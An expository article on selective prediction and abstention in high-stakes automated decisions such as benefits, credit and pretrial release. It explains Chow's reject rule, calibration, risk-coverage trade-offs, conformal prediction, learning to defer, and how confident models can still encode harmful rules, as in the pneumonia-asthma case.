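# Selective Prediction and Abstention in High-Stakes Automated Decisions

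## How automated decisions are made and what it means to abstain

Selective prediction is a machine learning method that lets a system abstain, or withhold its output, on a case when it is unsure. The abstention is called a deferral if a person then decides the case. Other options include using a more powerful model or collecting more data, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction.

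Abstention matters because institutions now use machine learning in decisions about people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, criminal justice, hiring, welfare eligibility, immigration and credit among the fields where models assist decision-makers. More than 60 per cent of the US population lives where courts use risk assessment tools in pretrial release decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Ideally, a model given a case beyond its abilities would return something like "I don't know". Most models in practical use cannot do this, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes.

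### From a prediction to a decision

A prediction is a claim about a case, such as that an applicant will probably repay a loan, while a decision is an action on a person, such as refusing the loan. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) distinguish the two in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* because a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it, and people can act on the same prediction in different ways. A bank that has estimated the chance of repayment still has to set the interest rate and consider its business strategy. Liu and colleagues point out that US courts use the same pretrial risk scores to decide whom to detain and whom to place under supervised release. Supervised release means electronic monitoring in Cook County, while a pilot programme in Queens offered counsellors and social services.

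The people who build a prediction model try to make it accurate, but the people who use it want good results from their decisions. A more accurate model does not always improve those results.

In an invented example, a woman applies for housing benefit, and the benefits office records her income, her rent, the size of her household and the months she has spent in her present job. These are the features. The office has trained a model on several years of old claims to predict whether a later check would uphold a claim. The model computes a score of 0.64 from her features, meaning an estimated 64 per cent chance that a check would uphold her claim. The office pays claims that score above a cut-off of 0.5 and refuses the rest, so it pays hers. Liu and colleagues explain that such cut-offs can come from a limited budget or from weighing the mistake of paying an invalid claim against that of refusing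 a valid one. The decision rule is the whole path from features to action.

The system can abstain after it has computed the score and before anyone acts on it. With two possible answers, the model's confidence in its prediction is the larger of the score and one minus the score, which here is 0.64. If the office has the system abstain whenever confidence is below a threshold of 0.8, every claim that scores between 0.2 and 0.8 goes to a caseworker, including this one. The system automatically pays a claim that scores 0.93 and refuses one that scores 0.12, since its confidence in that refusal is 0.88.

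Moving the cut-off changes which answer the system gives, while moving the threshold changes coverage, the share of claims that get an automatic answer. Some designers measure doubt by entropy instead of confidence, as Sargeant and colleagues do. Entropy is zero when the score is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one bit at 0.5. For a yes-or-no prediction, this is only a change of scale. A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to an entropy of about 0.72 bits, and a threshold at either value sends the same claims to the caseworker.

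In many offices a person makes every decision and the model only advises. Abstaining then means withholding the model's prediction from the caseworker, who sees it on claims where confidence is high and decides the others without it.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the system's own score for how likely its prediction is to match the recorded label, which in the housing example is the result of the later check. The score can be trusted to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies.

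If a model has a confidence of 0.7 on each of ten claims and seven of its predictions match the record, it is calibrated at that level. If only four match, it is overconfident by 0.3, the difference between its confidence and its accuracy. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses these same figures and adds that for a model to be fully calibrated, a share *c* of the predictions made with confidence *c* must be right at every confidence level. The usual summary measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions it holds.

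A model can have zero calibration error and still be useless for abstention. Suppose that seven in ten of all claims are valid, and that a model answers "valid, 0.7" every time, whatever the claim's features. It is right seven times in ten, so its calibration error is zero. But because its confidence never varies, a threshold of 0.8 would send every claim to the caseworker and a threshold of 0.6 would send none. Pavlovic gives a version of this case with pictures of cats. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, also warns that a model can look well calibrated while its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. Selective prediction needs confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which calibration alone does not provide.

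Calibration is also averaged over a population. A model can be calibrated for all claimants together but not for a particular group of them, if it is overconfident about that group and underconfident about the others. Sargeant and colleagues note that developers rarely check calibration even for the whole population, let alone group by group.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score of 0.64 can arise when the old files hold thousands of claims like this woman's and checks upheld 64 per cent of them, or when they hold only three such claims.

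In the thousands case, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the world. People with identical features end up with different outcomes, and more files of the same sort will not change that. Valdenegro-Toro compares it to measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading differs slightly and repeating the measurement does not make the next reading any less noisy. Aleatoric uncertainty also includes mistaken labels and disagreement among the people who assign them.

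When the files hold only three such claims, the uncertainty comes mostly from a lack of knowledge and is called epistemic. It can result from too little data or from a model whose form does not suit the problem. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a model trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat does tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats, and its confidence on cats is very low. Unlike repeating a measurement with the ruler, adding cat pictures and retraining the model reduces the uncertainty.

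Franc and Paplham (2025) define this distinction precisely in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*. They imagine an ideal predictor that knows exactly how features and outcomes are related. Even this predictor will sometimes be wrong, and its expected loss on a case is the uncertainty due to chance. A trained model will do worse on average, and the expected difference in loss, which they call regret, is the uncertainty due to limited knowledge. The two add up to the total uncertainty on that case. They observe that the classic theory of abstention dealt only with chance and assumed there was enough data to ignore the uncertainty due to limited knowledge.

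Which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what one decides to measure. Someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict a toss better than by guessing, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) points out that recording another fact about each case can reduce uncertainty that no number of further cases would remove. A caseworker who phones the claimant and asks for a payslip is doing roughly this, but one who only rereads the same four features has no obvious advantage over the model.

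Some researchers would drop the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that different authors use the two terms for several distinct mathematical quantities. They propose starting from the decision and its possible losses, and measuring uncertainty as the loss expected from the best action given current beliefs. This approach is cleaner, but the rough division is still useful because a system that checks only for ambiguity can miss cases unlike anything in its training data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) also treats ambiguity and unfamiliarity as separate grounds for abstaining.

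### What the model predicts and what the decision is for

A model's target is the recorded quantity it learns to predict. The goal is what the decision is meant to achieve. An institution can seldom record its goal directly, so its developers choose a target for which they have data and hope that it comes close to the goal. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined eight widely used or influential systems and described what each system's developers wanted to know and what its model predicts. Four of these systems are shown below.

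| System | What its developers wanted to know | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk in releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release, or the amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Entry to a programme for high-risk patients |
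| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |

The healthcare row shows how much the target and the goal can differ. Costs are easy to find in billing records, but a patient with poor access to care can be very ill and cost little. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, discusses this case. The usual account is that the developers wanted to find the sickest patients and picked a poor target. The chapter adds that the health system may simply have wanted to cut its costs, in which case the target suited the goal and the complaint should be about the goal.

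Confidence and calibration both refer to the target. In the housing example, a confidence of 0.9 is about the result of a later check, not about whether paying this woman's rent is the right thing to do.

### Where the rule comes from

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three forms of automation, and a benefits office could use any of them.

One way to automate a decision is to turn rules that people have already written into software. For example, the law sets an income limit, a programmer codes it, and the computer applies it to each claim. Employers do the same when they use software to reject every applicant who lacks a minimum qualification. This doesn't require machine learning, and the program returns a yes or a no without any measure of confidence.

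The office could instead train a model to imitate its caseworkers. This suits decisions that people have made by informal judgement rather than by a written rule. In the textbook's example, a model learns to give essays the marks that teachers gave to similar ones.

An organization can also have a computer learn the rule by predicting an outcome, which Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization. A lender looks at which past borrowers repaid and lends to applicants who resemble those who did. The computer sets how much each feature counts, based on what best predicts the outcome. People still choose which outcome to predict, and most of their deliberation goes into that choice.

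In practice the last two can be hard to tell apart. The housing model seems to predict an outcome, the result of a later check, but an inspector carried out that check and had to judge what counted as a valid claim. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that if the label is itself somebody's judgement, a model that appears to predict a fact about the world is actually imitating people.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

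Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider the stakes high when a decision allocates resources or opportunities that are critical to a person's life chances. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a similar criterion. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that Uber was fined 825 million euros over automated decisions under this article.

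A prediction can legally count as a decision, even though the theory separates the two. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. However, the referring German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score counts as a decision when the score plays a determining role in the granting of credit.

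High-stakes decisions are often also difficult because nobody can look up the right answer when the decision is made. Sargeant and colleagues note that in lending and criminal justice, the model predicts an event that has not happened and may never happen. The person who takes over a deferred case does not know the outcome either.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how much protection abstention offers. One position, set out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, is that a system should abstain when it is unsure. The system estimates where it is likely to err, withholds its decision in those cases, and leaves them to a process better able to handle them.

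Critics reply that confidence cannot reveal a harmful decision rule, meaning one that wrongs or injures people even when the system applies it exactly as built. They argue that a system can apply such a rule with high confidence, and that a confidence threshold will then let its decisions through.

Others want institutions either to check and justify the rule itself or not to automate the decision. They would examine which features the model uses and whether its target and the resulting action each serve a legitimate goal. Wang and colleagues would treat any use of predictive optimization as illegitimate until its developer has shown how it avoids the flaws they identify.

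## The case for abstaining when the model is unsure

A model is more accurate on some cases than on others. The housing model might be correct on nearly every claim that scores above 0.95 but on little more than half of those that score close to 0.5. If the office automates every decision, it acts on near-guesses in the second group, and the claimants bear the consequences. If the system abstains on those claims, the office keeps the speed of automation where the model is reliable, and caseworkers can focus on the claims where review is most likely to change the result.

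Professionals already hold off on decisions when they are unsure. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a doctor who receives contradictory test results, declines to make a diagnosis, and orders new tests or consults colleagues. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a similar approach to content moderation on online platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

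Abstention also gives an institution some control over its error rate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a classifier for which the user sets a tolerable error rate. The classifier then answers as many cases as it can within that limit.

### Chow's rule

The basic theory comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters. In 1957 Chow published the rule for when to abstain, and in 1970 proved more about it. Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

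Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and an abstention costs *d*, a number between 0 and 1. Let *m* be the probability of the most likely class, given the features of the case. If the system predicts that class, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *m*, so its expected cost is 1 − *m*. If it abstains, the cost is *d*. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − *m* is greater than *d*, so the system should abstain when

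*m* < 1 − *d*.

With *d* = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, as in the benefits office. By choosing that threshold, the office in effect treats an error as five times as bad as a review. With only two possible answers, *m* can never be below 0.5, so abstaining is never the better choice if a review is more than half as bad as an error.

Chow also proved that if *m* is the true probability, no rule with the same abstention rate has fewer expected errors than thresholding *m*. A rule that abstains equally often but on different cases must answer some cases where *m* is below the threshold and abstain on an equal share where *m* is above it. Swapping the two groups lowers the expected number of errors.

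The 1970 paper also shows that the error rate among answered cases cannot exceed *d*, because each of those cases has a chance of error of at most *d*. The abstention cost *d* is also the average number of errors prevented by each additional abstention at the margin. With *d* = 0.2, sending another hundred borderline claims to caseworkers prevents about twenty automatic errors. The first abstentions prevent the most errors, as each can remove almost half an error on a yes-or-no question, and later ones prevent steadily fewer. Chow remarked that this fitted engineers' experience that removing the last few errors usually took an excessive number of rejections.

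The expected error rate on the answered cases can be calculated without checking any answers. If *m* is the chance of being right on each case, the rate is the average of 1 − *m* over those cases. This appealed to Chow because finding errors in large test sets required expensive human inspection.

All of this depends on knowing the true probabilities, which real systems only estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

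### When some mistakes are worse than others

Separate thresholds also make sense when some mistakes do more harm than others. Chow's 1957 paper already allowed for this, since misreading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than misreading it as a nine. The general rule is to calculate the expected loss of every available action, including abstention, and choose the action with the lowest.

Suppose the benefits office assigns a loss of 20 to a wrongful denial, 5 to a wrongful payment and 1 to a review. If *p* is the probability that the claimant is ineligible, the expected loss is 5*p* from paying the claim and 20(1 − *p*) from denying it. Paying is better than a review when 5*p* < 1, which means *p* is below 0.2. Denying is better than a review when 20(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* is above 0.95. The system should send everything in between to a caseworker.

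| Probability of ineligibility | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of denying | Cost of review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.35 | 18.60 | 1 | Pay |
| 0.36 | 1.80 | 12.80 | 1 | Review |
| 0.88 | 4.40 | 2.40 | 1 | Review |
| 0.97 | 4.85 | 0.60 | 1 | Deny |

The second row shows the woman's claim, which scored 0.64. The third shows the claim that scored 0.12, which the office refused automatically under a single threshold of 0.8. A 12 per cent chance of wrongly denying someone housing support is now enough to justify a review, so a caseworker sees the claim. The office now pays automatically only when confidence is above 0.8, and denies automatically only when it is above 0.95.

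The costs also determine whether abstention is worthwhile. Without caseworkers, the office would pay when *p* is below 0.8 and deny when it is above. At 0.8, both actions have an expected cost of 4, the highest under this rule. If a review cost more than 4, then by its own figures the office would do better never to abstain.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Many institutions would struggle to put numbers on these costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting the relative costs of a driving error and of disengaging an autopilot. An institution can instead limit the error rate directly, but it then needs a way to measure errors in a system that does not always answer.

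El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, supply the standard definitions. Let *f* be the classifier, and let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the system answers case *x* and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the expected value of *g*, or the share of cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases:

selective risk = E[loss(*f*(*X*), *Y*) · *g*(*X*)] / E[*g*(*X*)].

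If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases. A system that decides 700 of 1,000 claims and gets 21 of them wrong has a coverage of 70 per cent and a selective risk of 3 per cent. The other 300 claims do not affect the selective risk, whatever the caseworkers do with them.

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. To draw it, the office lists its 1,000 claims from most to least confident and keeps a running count of the errors. If there are 4 errors in the first 400 claims, 21 in the first 700 and 90 in the whole list, the curve passes through a risk of 1 per cent at 40 per cent coverage, 3 per cent at 70 per cent and 9 per cent at full coverage.

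The shape of the curve depends on how well confidence ranks the claims. If the scores were random, the risk would stay at about 9 per cent however often the system abstained. If the 90 errors were the 90 claims with the lowest scores, the system could answer the other 91 per cent without a mistake. Real systems fall short of that ideal, even well-calibrated ones.

An institution can choose its point on the curve by fixing the highest risk it will accept and maximising coverage, or by fixing coverage and minimising risk. An office with a set number of caseworkers may have to fix coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that theorists knew the best strategy for Chow's cost-based problem but had not proved which strategy is best when the institution limits risk instead. According to Ruggieri and Pugnana, the cost-based and selective approaches have similar optimal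 strategies.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked whether a system could reach zero risk and still answer some cases. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule belongs to a known family of candidates. Their system keeps every candidate that fits all the training cases, and it answers a new case only when all the remaining candidates agree. The true rule always fits the training cases, so it is always among those candidates and a unanimous answer is never wrong. If the family is finite, the guaranteed upper limit on the abstention rate shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training cases.

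At best, abstention can guarantee zero errors on the cases a model does decide, but only under strict conditions. Even without noise, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution on which any linear classifier with that guarantee would have to abstain on everything. In benefits work, people with identical features can have different outcomes, so the office has to accept an error limit above zero.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

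The simplest way to keep the error rate under a limit is to try thresholds on past cases and pick one where the observed error rate is low enough. This is risky because a threshold can look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure accounts for luck, and it requires a trained classifier, a score that ranks its predictions by confidence, a target *r* for the selective risk, a tolerated chance of failure *δ*, and a set of *m* labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.

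1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and use the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold.
2. Count the cases at or above the threshold, and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true selective risk from these two counts.
4. If the bound is below *r*, lower the threshold so that the system answers more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat the search, halving the remaining range each time, for *k* rounds, where *k* is the logarithm of *m* to base 2, rounded up. Return the last threshold and its bound.

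The third step does most of the work. Suppose that the system answered *n* of the labelled cases and made *e* errors. The bound is the error rate *b* at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

probability of at most *e* errors in *n* cases, if the true error rate is *b* = *δ* / *k*.

The binomial distribution gives this probability exactly. Dividing *δ* by *k* corrects for looking at the data *k* times, since each look is another chance to get a lucky result.

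With 1,024 labelled claims, there are ten rounds. Let *δ* be 0.01, and suppose the system answers 500 claims at some threshold and gets 5 wrong. The observed error rate is 1 per cent, but the bound is just over 3 per cent. Even with no errors in 500 claims, the bound would be about 1.4 per cent. An office that wants to promise very few errors therefore needs many labelled cases.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score. A poor score reduces coverage, because the system has to abstain more often to stay within the limit. The procedure uses the score only to rank cases, so the score does not have to be a true probability, as it does under Chow's rule.

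Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and a similar number to test it, with *δ* set at 0.001. The table gives their results for a network called ResNet-50. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five top-ranked labels.

| Target risk | Error on test images | Coverage on test images |
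|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85% | 38.1% |
| 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |
| 3% | 2.73% | 71.0% |
| 5% | 4.64% | 88.5% |
| 7% | 6.29% | 94.8% |

In 2017 an error rate of 2 per cent on this task was unprecedented, and the network achieved it by declining to label about 40 per cent of the images. The network is now dated, but the table still shows how much a strict limit can reduce coverage. Lowering the target error from 3 per cent to 1 per cent almost halved it. The test error stayed below the target in every run that Geifman and El-Yaniv reported, on this and two smaller image collections.

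### A recent test on identifying molecules

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to mass spectrometry, in which a machine breaks up a molecule and records the masses of the pieces. A model then ranks candidate molecules by how well they fit the pattern of masses. Clinical laboratories use such identifications to diagnose inherited metabolic disorders, and a wrong identification can delay or misdirect the diagnosis.

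At full coverage, the main model, an ensemble of five networks, ranked the right molecule first for only 13.1 per cent of the 17,556 test spectra, all from molecules absent from the training data. It ranked the right molecule in the top twenty for 47.6 per cent.

Jürgens and colleagues compared many confidence scores on a scale where 0 means a perfect ordering of errors and 1 means abstaining at random. For the model's first choice, the best score was total uncertainty about which candidate was right, at 0.347. The probability of the top candidate, which takes much less computation, came close at 0.366. But uncertainty about the molecule's structural features scored 0.917, little better than chance. A model can assign high confidence to the features and still pick the wrong molecule, because several candidates may share them. Confidence scores were useful only when they measured confidence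 in the same prediction that the laboratory wanted to get right.

Abstention can filter out a weak model's wrong answers but cannot add right ones, so these figures also limit how many answers a laboratory can accept. Only 13.1 per cent of the first choices are right, so a laboratory that tolerates a 5 per cent error rate could accept at most about 14 per cent of them, even if it could rank them perfectly. If it only needs the right molecule to appear somewhere in a list of twenty, the limit rises to about 50 per cent.

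### Conformal prediction

A system using conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

Suppose the office has 99 past claims with known results. For each claim, it takes the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and subtracts it from one, so a higher number means a worse prediction. The 95th smallest of these numbers is, say, 0.7. For a new claim, the office keeps every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.3.

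This works because, if the new claim is of the same kind as the old ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The number therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the old numbers, in which case the set includes the correct answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

The office can use this as an abstention rule by acting when the set holds exactly one answer and sending the claim to a caseworker otherwise. The set for the claim that scored 0.93 has only "valid" in it, so the system pays the claim. The woman's claim goes to a caseworker because its set holds both answers, with scores of 0.64 and 0.36 that are each above 0.3.

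The 95 per cent applies to all claims together, including those the system passes on, so the automatic decisions may be less than 95 per cent reliable. If 60 per cent of claims yield a single answer and all the failures fall among them, up to 5 in every 60 automatic decisions could be wrong, or about 8 per cent. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure would give a more direct guarantee to an office that cares mainly about its automatic decisions.

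When the model predicts a quantity instead of a class, conformal methods produce an interval, and a system can abstain when the interval is wide. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, warn that a wide interval does not always mean a large error, and that forecasts with narrow intervals can be consistently wrong. They trained a second model to predict the size of the forecasting error from the recent shape of the series. In most of their comparisons, that model ranked the forecasts better than interval width did.

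### Learning to defer

Chow's rule penalises every abstention equally, as though the caseworker were equally good at every claim. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops this assumption. Its example is a melanoma detector that is inaccurate on tumours without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The model should also defer more readily on illnesses that the doctor knows well.

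Madras and colleagues train the system to minimise the sum of the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the person's loss on the cases it defers. They prove that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the person's loss is constant. They also recommend deferring fewer cases from a group if the person is biased against that group and the model is less biased.

Mozannar and Sontag derive the best rule when every error costs the same. Let *m* again be the probability of the most likely class, and let *q* be the probability that the expert is right on a case with these features. The system should defer when

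*m* ≤ *q*.

For the woman's claim, *m* is 0.64. The system should defer if caseworkers are right about such claims 90 per cent of the time, but not if they are right only 55 per cent of the time. The threshold is now different for every case. The caseworker may also have information that the model lacks, such as what the claimant explained over the phone, which raises *q* when it helps.

Mozannar and Sontag train a single model with "defer" as one more class, rather than training a classifier, then a second model to estimate *q*, and comparing the two. Their loss rewards the model for giving probability to the correct label and, when the expert's recorded answer was correct, to "defer" as well. A small model can then use more of its capacity on cases the expert finds difficult and less on cases the expert will take over.

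A test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, paired the joint system with a simulated expert whose answers came from crowdworkers' recorded labels. The expert alone was right 95.2 per cent of the time on average. The joint system answered 51.7 per cent of the pictures itself and got 99.2 per cent of those right, and together the system and expert were right 96.3 per cent of the time. Comparing two separately trained confidence scores let the system answer more of the pictures itself, 79.5 per cent, but combined accuracy was only 95.1 per cent, about the same as the expert alone. The joint system therefore spared the expert about half of the work, and the two together made slightly fewer errors than the expert alone.

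Better accuracy does not necessarily make a system fairer. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When they combined the two by comparing confidence scores, the gap grew to 0.449, about twice the classifier's. Their method did not do significantly better on this measure.

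Both papers used simulated decision-makers, so their results show that the mathematics works when the expert's errors follow a stable pattern. To apply the mathematics, an office would need a record of its caseworkers' decisions on claims for which it also knows the correct result.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees require future cases to resemble the calibration cases, the labelled cases that the office used to set the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction requires only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which every ordering of the cases is equally likely. A recession or a change in the benefit rules could break either condition, and the procedure has no check that would alert the office.

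Inácio and colleagues measured what happens to abstention when the data change. Within one collection of time series, the predicted and actual rankings of errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.90. The predicted ranking became worse when they applied the system unchanged to a different collection, but recovered substantially after they retrained the system on 30 per cent of the new data. An office can retrain its system in a similar way, but only after it has collected labels for the new kind of claim.

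Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate across all automatic decisions. With a selective risk of 2 per cent, a group that makes up a tenth of those decisions could have an error rate of 20 per cent if there were no errors outside it. The guarantee can also fail, with probability *δ*, because the calibration cases happen to be unrepresentative.

The guarantees also assume that the recorded label is the right measure of success. Selective risk, like confidence, is measured only against that label. If the later checks are too strict on some claimants, the system can repeat the checks' mistakes and still stay within its error limit.

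Finally, the case for abstaining assumes a competent fallback. Threshold selection and conformal prediction promise nothing about the cases that the system passes on, yet these count towards the results of the office as a whole:

total error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate of the fallback.

Suppose the system decides 60 per cent of claims with a 2 per cent error rate and defers the rest to caseworkers, and that the model would have been wrong on 20 per cent of the deferred claims. Full automation would give a total error rate of 9.2 per cent. If caseworkers get 5 per cent of the deferred claims wrong, the total falls to 3.2 per cent. If they are tired or rushed and get 25 per cent wrong, it rises to 11.2 per cent, which is worse than full automation. The automatic decisions meet their 2 per cent limit in both cases.

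## The case that a learned rule can be harmful and confident at once

A model's confidence measures how likely the recorded label is, so a system can be confident, and right about the label, while taking an action that hurts someone. Suppose the inspectors who later check housing claims mark a claim as not upheld whenever the claimant misses the appointment. People who have just started a job often cannot get the morning off, so many of their valid claims fail the check. The model learns from these records that a short time in the current job predicts an invalid claim. A man who started work three weeks ago then applies, and his claim scores 0.03. The model's confidence in a denial is therefore 0.97, above even the stricter threshold of 0.95 for denials, so the system refuses him without involving a caseworker. The prediction is sound, since he probably would have failed the check, but the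 refusal denies him money he was entitled to.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary decision. Decision-makers may apply a rule inconsistently, or they may consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. A confidence threshold picks out cases where a rule's answer is doubtful, so it would flag few, if any, of the coach's decisions, because the colour of a sneaker is easy to see.

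### Selective risk and expected harm

The earlier formula for selective risk, in which *g*(*X*) is 1 for the cases the system answers and 0 for the rest, was

selective risk = E[loss(*f*(*X*), *Y*) · *g*(*X*)] / E[*g*(*X*)].

A formula for harm needs the actions. Let *a*(*x*) be the action the system takes on case *x*, let *b*(*x*) be what the institution would have done without the system, and let *L*(*x*, action) be the expected loss to a person with features *x* under a given action. Then

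expected harm = E[(*L*(*X*, *a*(*X*)) − *L*(*X*, *b*(*X*))) · *g*(*X*)] / E[*g*(*X*)].

Selective risk and harm are both averages over the cases the system decides. The label appears only in the formula for selective risk, and the actions appear only in the formula for harm. The comparison with earlier practice follows *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023), in which a prediction model is harmful to a group of patients if the group has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one.

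Raising the confidence threshold removes the least confident cases from the averages for both selective risk and harm per decision. This usually lowers selective risk, but it lowers harm per decision only if the removed cases were more harmful on average than the rest. Harm per decision stays about the same if harm is unrelated to confidence, and it rises if the confident actions are the harmful ones.

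For some tasks the two quantities do move together. Chow's machines read printed characters. The label is exactly what the user wants to know, and acting on a reading does not change the character on the page, so abstaining on smudged characters prevents real mistakes. The quantities can diverge when the label leaves out something that matters, as in the housing example, or when the action changes the predicted outcome, which was the danger with a set of pneumonia models from the 1990s.

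### A model that learned that asthma lowers risk

The models came from a project on cost-effective healthcare. They were meant to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Inpatient care for pneumonia cost on average 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, 2005). Treatment at home would also benefit low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weakened immune systems (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

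*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compares eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they plotted the death rate among patients predicted to survive against the share of patients predicted to survive. This is in effect a risk-coverage curve for a system that either predicts survival or abstains. When the models picked out roughly the safest 30 per cent of patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those patients died.

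One of the eight methods was a program that learns if-then rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) made the program more cautious by raising the penalty for calling a patient low-risk when that patient later died, relative to the penalty for the opposite mistake.

| Penalty ratio | Share of test patients called low-risk | Deaths among them | Death rate |
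|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 422 of 4,305 | 9.8% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 88 of 2,926 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 15 of 1,521 | 1.0% |
| 80 | 6.6% | 1 of 287 | 0.3% |

The clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of about 1 per cent among patients labelled low-risk, and the program achieved this while labelling a third of the patients low-risk, which was a success by the standard of selective risk. But the decision was whether to send patients home, and the table shows only how they fared in hospital, because every patient in the data had received hospital care. To apply the results to that decision, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

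A rule-learning program trained on pneumonia records produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule described a true pattern in the records. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Acting on a "low-risk" prediction would have taken away the treatment that kept their death rate low.

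The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 14,199 patients, the networks' advantage was only about 0.02. The researchers decided against using the networks on patients despite their accuracy. They reasoned that if the simple program had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely found it too.

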